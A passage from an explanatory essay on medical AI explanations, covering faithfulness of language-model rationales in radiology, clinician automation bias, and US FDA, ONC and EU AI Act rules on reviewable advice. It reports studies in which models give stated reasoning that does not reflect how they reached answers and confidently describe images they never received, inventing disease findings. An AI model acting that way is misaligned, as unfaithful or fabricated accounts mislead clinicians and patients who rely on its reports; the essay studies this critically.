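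The way the researchers presented the edit made a large difference. When they supplied the same altered text as outside evidence instead of as the model's own words, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time. A model's measured faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the test used. Both models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right, which is a serious weakness in radiology. An answer that follows from the text can still be wrong about the patient if the text doesn't match the image.

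A correct answer does not guarantee that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models in clinical decision support, reports that the stated reasoning often had less causal influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. One possible reason is that a model can answer easy questions without the steps it writes down. Barez and colleagues note that on hard problems a model may need the written steps to reach an answer. Faithfulness could therefore vary from case to case, and a radiologist can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning in a given case is faithful.

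### Reasons a radiologist can check

A radiologist may not always need to know how a model reached its diagnosis. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying it from similar cases in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis. A doctor can still use it as a justification to verify the diagnosis, but only if she can test that justification herself.

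An attribution can't be checked this way. "Lactate +14" is a statement about the model, and no examination of the patient could show it to be false. A written rationale makes statements about the patient. For the woman with the suspected clot in her lung, an invented case, they could include these:

| Step in the rationale | How to check it |
|---|---|
| She had a knee replacement two weeks ago | Look in her record |
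| A vessel in the right lung is blocked | Look at that vessel on the scan |
| Knee surgery raises the risk of clots | Use medical knowledge or a reference |
| A clot explains her breathlessness better than pneumonia does | Weigh all the findings, including any the rationale leaves out |

If the radiologist finds the blockage, she has good evidence of a clot regardless of why the model suggested one, even if the only reason was the word "breathless".

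Checking a language model's stated reasoning against the image is essential because the model can describe an image it has never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. In medical examples, Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings were heavily biased towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks that would need immediate treatment. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without receiving any X-rays, it beat the average radiologist by more than 10% on a test of such questions and wrote explanations comparable to those of models that could see the images.

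Asadi and colleagues conclude that inspecting the reasoning alone can't reveal this failure. A radiologist with the scan open would quickly notice if the vessel in question looked normal. A family doctor who reads only the text, or a patient at home, couldn't make that check.

A rationale can also pass every individual check and still mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, judged whether an AI system's findings were present on chest X-rays. The system was right 70% of the time and gave no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated each explanation's factual correctness, which is separate from whether the finding was right and whether the explanation was faithful.

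When the AI's finding was wrong but its written explanation was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when it gave no explanation. An accurate description of a shadow in the lung may fit fluid as well as pneumonia. This is why the last row of the table matters most. The clinician has to ask what else the true statements could mean, and whether the rationale leaves out a finding that counts against the AI's conclusion.

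This experiment offers some support for the idea that marks on the image help readers judge a written explanation, which the skin cancer studies left open. When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those who also had a heat map. When right findings came with accurate explanations and wrong findings with inaccurate ones, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit, though participants rated it the most useful. The system was much simpler than today's language models. Across all cases, the four displays didn't differ significantly, so the benefit of combining text and heat map depended on wrong findings coming with inaccurate explanations.

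Checking an explanation also takes time. Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with text and a heat map. Seven extra seconds is little for one image, but it adds up to more than ten minutes over 100 patients, and a thorough check of a 189-word rationale would probably take longer.

### What checking cannot recover

If the radiologist checks the vessel that the model said was blocked and finds it open, she has one less reason to think there's a clot. But she can't dismiss the model's diagnosis as based on a mistake unless the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the diagnosis. Otherwise, she has to judge the diagnosis some other way, for example by how accurate the model has been in the past.

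She also can't tell how much the model's agreement adds to what she already knows. If the model just repeated the "clot?" that the referring doctor wrote on the request, its answer adds no new evidence, and a rationale full of correct observations about the scan would hide this.

An unfaithful rationale doesn't help engineers find a model's systematic faults either. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps at least showed that the pneumonia score depended on the bones. A language model with the same fault could write fluently about the lungs, and an engineer who trusted that explanation would look for the problem in the wrong place.

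For the same reason, the stated reasoning can't show whether the model used the scan at all after a diagnosis is missed. Investigators would have to run the case again without the image, or with one finding altered, and see whether the answer changed. They can do this only if the hospital has kept the inputs and still has access to the same version of the model.

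## Rules in the United States and Europe that define explanation by its use

After a missed diagnosis, an investigator may ask how the model produced its output and whether the doctor could have checked it. Some laws give developers a reason, or a duty, to make such checking possible. They specify what a professional should be able to do with the information provided, such as review or override a recommendation, and leave the form of the explanation largely open. In that respect they define explanation by its use, as the functional account does.

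### An exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, and the developer may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
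- It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its purpose is to let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer doesn't intend her to rely primarily on them.

Under the exemption, Congress lets a clinician's own review replace the FDA's if she can judge the grounds for the software's advice. Otherwise, the FDA can ask for evidence that the software is safe and effective. Holm contrasted the Explanation View with the Validation View, but American law accepts either for this purpose.

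Most of the systems researchers have used to test explanations don't qualify for the exemption, because they analyse images. Software that reads chest X-rays, mammograms or photographs of moles is a device, however good its heat maps are. Software that assesses a baby's movements on video is presumably a device too. The review test matters for software that works from a patient's records, such as the prototype at the HIV clinic in South Carolina.

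### Two ranked lists of treatments

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out what developers should disclose to pass the review test. The guidance is not binding, so developers can try to pass in other ways. The FDA recommends that they state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should identify the inputs and explain how staff should obtain them and how good the data need to be. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies a lot. The doctor of the 74-year-old man on the surgical ward needed this information about patient groups.

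Most of this is what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation, and it is the same for every patient. But the FDA also wants the output to include relevant facts about the individual patient and to point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. It makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. It advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

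Two of the FDA's examples differ almost only in what the clinician can see. Both describe programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments based on a patient's diagnosis and details such as age. In both cases the decision isn't urgent, and the developer has clearly identified the users, patients and inputs.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Available, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available |
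| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the official labelling | Shown | Not shown |
| Status | Exempt | Medical device |

An oncologist who doubts the drug at the top of the list can open the study that best matches her patient. If the study excluded people with kidney disease, which her patient has, she has a reason to move to the next drug. A psychiatrist looking at the list of depression treatments can accept or ignore the order, but has no evidence to check it against.

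The oncologist is reading medical evidence rather than an account of a model's calculations. A machine learning model is harder to review this way because it relies on a pattern in thousands of records. In another of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. It fails the review test because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, give enough detail about the data for a clinician to tell whether the results apply to her patients, or show the key variables that influenced each recommendation.

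A feature attribution would be an obvious way to show those variables, but the FDA sets no minimum fidelity or stability for one. A developer could perhaps satisfy the FDA with lists as unstable as those Brankovic and colleagues tested. The wording of the statute arguably requires more, because a clinician who sees variables that the model didn't rely on isn't reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

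### Decisions that cannot wait

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review test because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's reasoning is based on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The FDA expects more of this when there is no time to consider other information.

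The FDA lists sepsis alerts among its examples of software that remains a device, so COMPOSER's list of top reasons wouldn't exempt it. A small change in purpose can also determine whether the FDA regulates software. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if it predicted heart trouble within the next 24 hours.

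This rule gives too little weight to explanations that a doctor can judge in seconds, as in the epidural example. But it still allows urgent advice and lets developers explain it. Someone other than the doctor may have to test the software first, which is sensible when she has little chance to catch its errors herself.

A bigger problem is that clinicians can be short of time when the patient isn't in danger. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed were in a hurry, although a screening mammogram is not an emergency. Their software would be a device anyway, because it analyses images. But a tool that suggests follow-up from written mammogram reports could pass the review test if its developer expects clinicians to have enough time, and a clinic with the same workload could still buy it.

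### What the FDA changed in 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without asking for public comment, which they find unusual for changes that were more than minor. The law firm Cooley took a milder view, describing the updates as incremental in the subtitle of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

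The FDA still holds that software that issues a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does more than support a professional's judgement, so the exemption doesn't cover it. But the agency now says it won't enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Examples include recommending a particular antibiotic, or naming one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

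The software helps to decide whether there is only one appropriate option. If it wrongly treats the alternatives as improbable, the doctor sees only one diagnosis. A list might not protect her, though, since lists also steered physicians towards poor treatments in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues. The change makes the review test more important, because a doctor who sees one answer relies more on being able to check the reasons for it.

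The other change concerns urgent decisions. Under the 2022 version, software that gave advice on these failed the requirement to support a professional's judgement instead of directing it. The FDA now treats urgency mainly as part of the review test. National Law Review pointed out a sentence left over from the old approach and suggested that it might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the sentence in a corrected version on 29 January, though several examples, including the sepsis alert, still cite both requirements. Software for urgent decisions is still regulated as a device, but now mostly because the clinician can't use the explanation in time.

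### A federal label and its removal

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required developers to disclose information about predictive tools whether or not the tools were medical devices. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of hospitals reported having it in 2024.

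From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance in validation, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the information was meant to help users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and effective, among other things. This purpose is close to critical engagement, but it applies to the tool as a whole rather than to a single output.

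The information had to be in plain language, but it didn't have to be on the same screen as the prediction. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says developers could put it behind a link. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!", so it apparently didn't expect every clinician to come across them during a shift.

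ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a rule published on 28 October 2026, and effective from 28 December, removes all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and the final rule removes only 14, but ONC still went ahead with this change. The American Hospital Association had asked it not to, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

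ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason concerns whether the disclosures help anyone. But ONC made the proposal in December 2025, when the requirement had been in force for less than a year. Bedside clinicians may also be the wrong group to judge usefulness by, since a hospital committee could make good use of a label when choosing between two sepsis models, even if no nurse ever opens it.

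Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers may have duties under FDA rules and laws against discrimination. A developer who wants to avoid device regulation still has a reason to disclose most of this information, because the FDA recommends providing much of it to meet the review test.

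### What the EU's AI Act requires, and for which systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and medical software can fall into this category in two ways. First, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a sepsis model or a melanoma classifier would normally be high-risk. Second, software can be high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes triaging emergency patients.

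Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is the organisation or person using the system, often the hospital rather than the doctor. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any technical features that help explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't require every system to produce an explanation of every output.

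Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These are reasonable aims, but some are much easier to meet than others. Every clinician in the Michigan trial could override the biased scores, but they had difficulty knowing when to do so. Awareness may not help much either, since warning people about AI errors helped only a little in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

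Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, covering the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes most medical devices.

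| | Most diagnostic and treatment software | Emergency triage systems |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the high-risk category | Medical device law | Annex III list |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Doesn't apply unless the use is also on the list | Applies |

The dates reflect amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Medical devices could move to a part of the Act under which Articles 13 and 14 wouldn't apply to them directly, as the European Commission proposed in December 2025.

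Under Article 86, a patient who waited for hours because a triage system gave her a low priority could ask the hospital what part the system played. The article would not give this right to the woman for whom an AI system recommended removing both breasts, or to Hal, for whom one recommended palliative care over chemotherapy. They have at least as strong a claim to an explanation, since they must choose a treatment, but they would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on informed consent.

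### Whether a defensible decision needs an explanation

Melissa McCradden and colleagues argue that an explanation is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a legally defensible decision. The Michigan trial illustrates why it isn't sufficient. The heat map highlighting the patient's bones would hardly help a clinician defend a diagnosis of pneumonia, and it might weaken her defense, because it gave her a reason for doubt that she overlooked.

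Duke's Sepsis Watch shows why an explanation isn't always necessary. Its coloured card gives no reasons, but an emergency physician who starts antibiotics after the nurse's call can point to the patient's fever, blood pressure and test results, which are good grounds for treatment whatever the model relied on. This defence is less useful when the physician has no such evidence, as when a patient looks well and only the model's prediction suggests illness. She would then have to defend her trust in the model, and its tested record would probably help her more than a list of its inputs would.

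A 2025 review by Blackman and Veerapen includes the argument that clinicians need only be "comfortably satisfied" with a system. Blackman and Veerapen think many arguments for requiring explanations confuse using an unexplainable model with letting it decide, or with using nothing else. They find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but a doctor who also examines the patient and reads the test results hasn't handed over the decision.

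They also compare AI with clinical practice guidelines to dispute the claim that a doctor who uses an unexplainable model fails in her duty of care towards the evidence. Doctors routinely follow guidelines without checking all the research behind them. The comparison works well for a model with published and independent tests, but less well for a proprietary one, because a doctor who doubts a guideline can usually look up the reasoning. The FDA relies on this difference in one of its examples, where it exempts software that suggests treatments for kidney failure because the software names the guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria.

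None of this conflicts with the American exemption, which doesn't forbid doctors to use unexplained advice. Under the exemption, software can be sold without device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its advice. This rests on the doubtful assumption that a clinician who has received the basis can use it.

### Whether regulators ask for evidence

Disclosure doesn't show that clinicians can use what they have been told, and in trials they have often missed a model's errors despite explanations. The American statute doesn't settle whether they can, because its criterion is what the software is *intended* to enable. The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence when it says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the review test. It doesn't say which cases, or what clinicians would have to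 be able to do in the usability testing.

For some image-reading software, FDA regulations require results showing that radiologists perform better with the device. Such results are much stronger evidence of usefulness than disclosure, but they apply to the device as a whole. A product could pass because its predictions are accurate, even if its heat maps don't help the radiologists.

In Europe, Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, including those on transparency and oversight. Article 9 doesn't specify an experiment to test whether people notice wrong outputs. A developer might try to comply by documenting that the screen has an override button and the manual has a paragraph on automation bias.

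The developer of the cancer software could run a more demanding test without a large clinical trial, by giving oncologists written cases in which some of the rankings are wrong, perhaps because the program matched the patient to an unsuitable study. Half the oncologists would see only the ranked list, and half would also see the studies. If the oncologists who saw the studies rejected more of the wrong rankings without rejecting more of the right ones, the developer would have evidence that clinicians can review the basis for the rankings as the statute intends.

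Such a test would cost money, and the exemption exists partly to spare developers the expense of proving that low-risk software works. Regulators could reasonably skip the test for a program that looks up drug interactions, because a doctor can check the answer in a reference book. The case for testing is stronger when a machine learning model ranks treatments from thousands of records. The exemption removes the FDA's review of such a model on the assumption that the clinician can do her own, but she may have only a short list of variables to work from.
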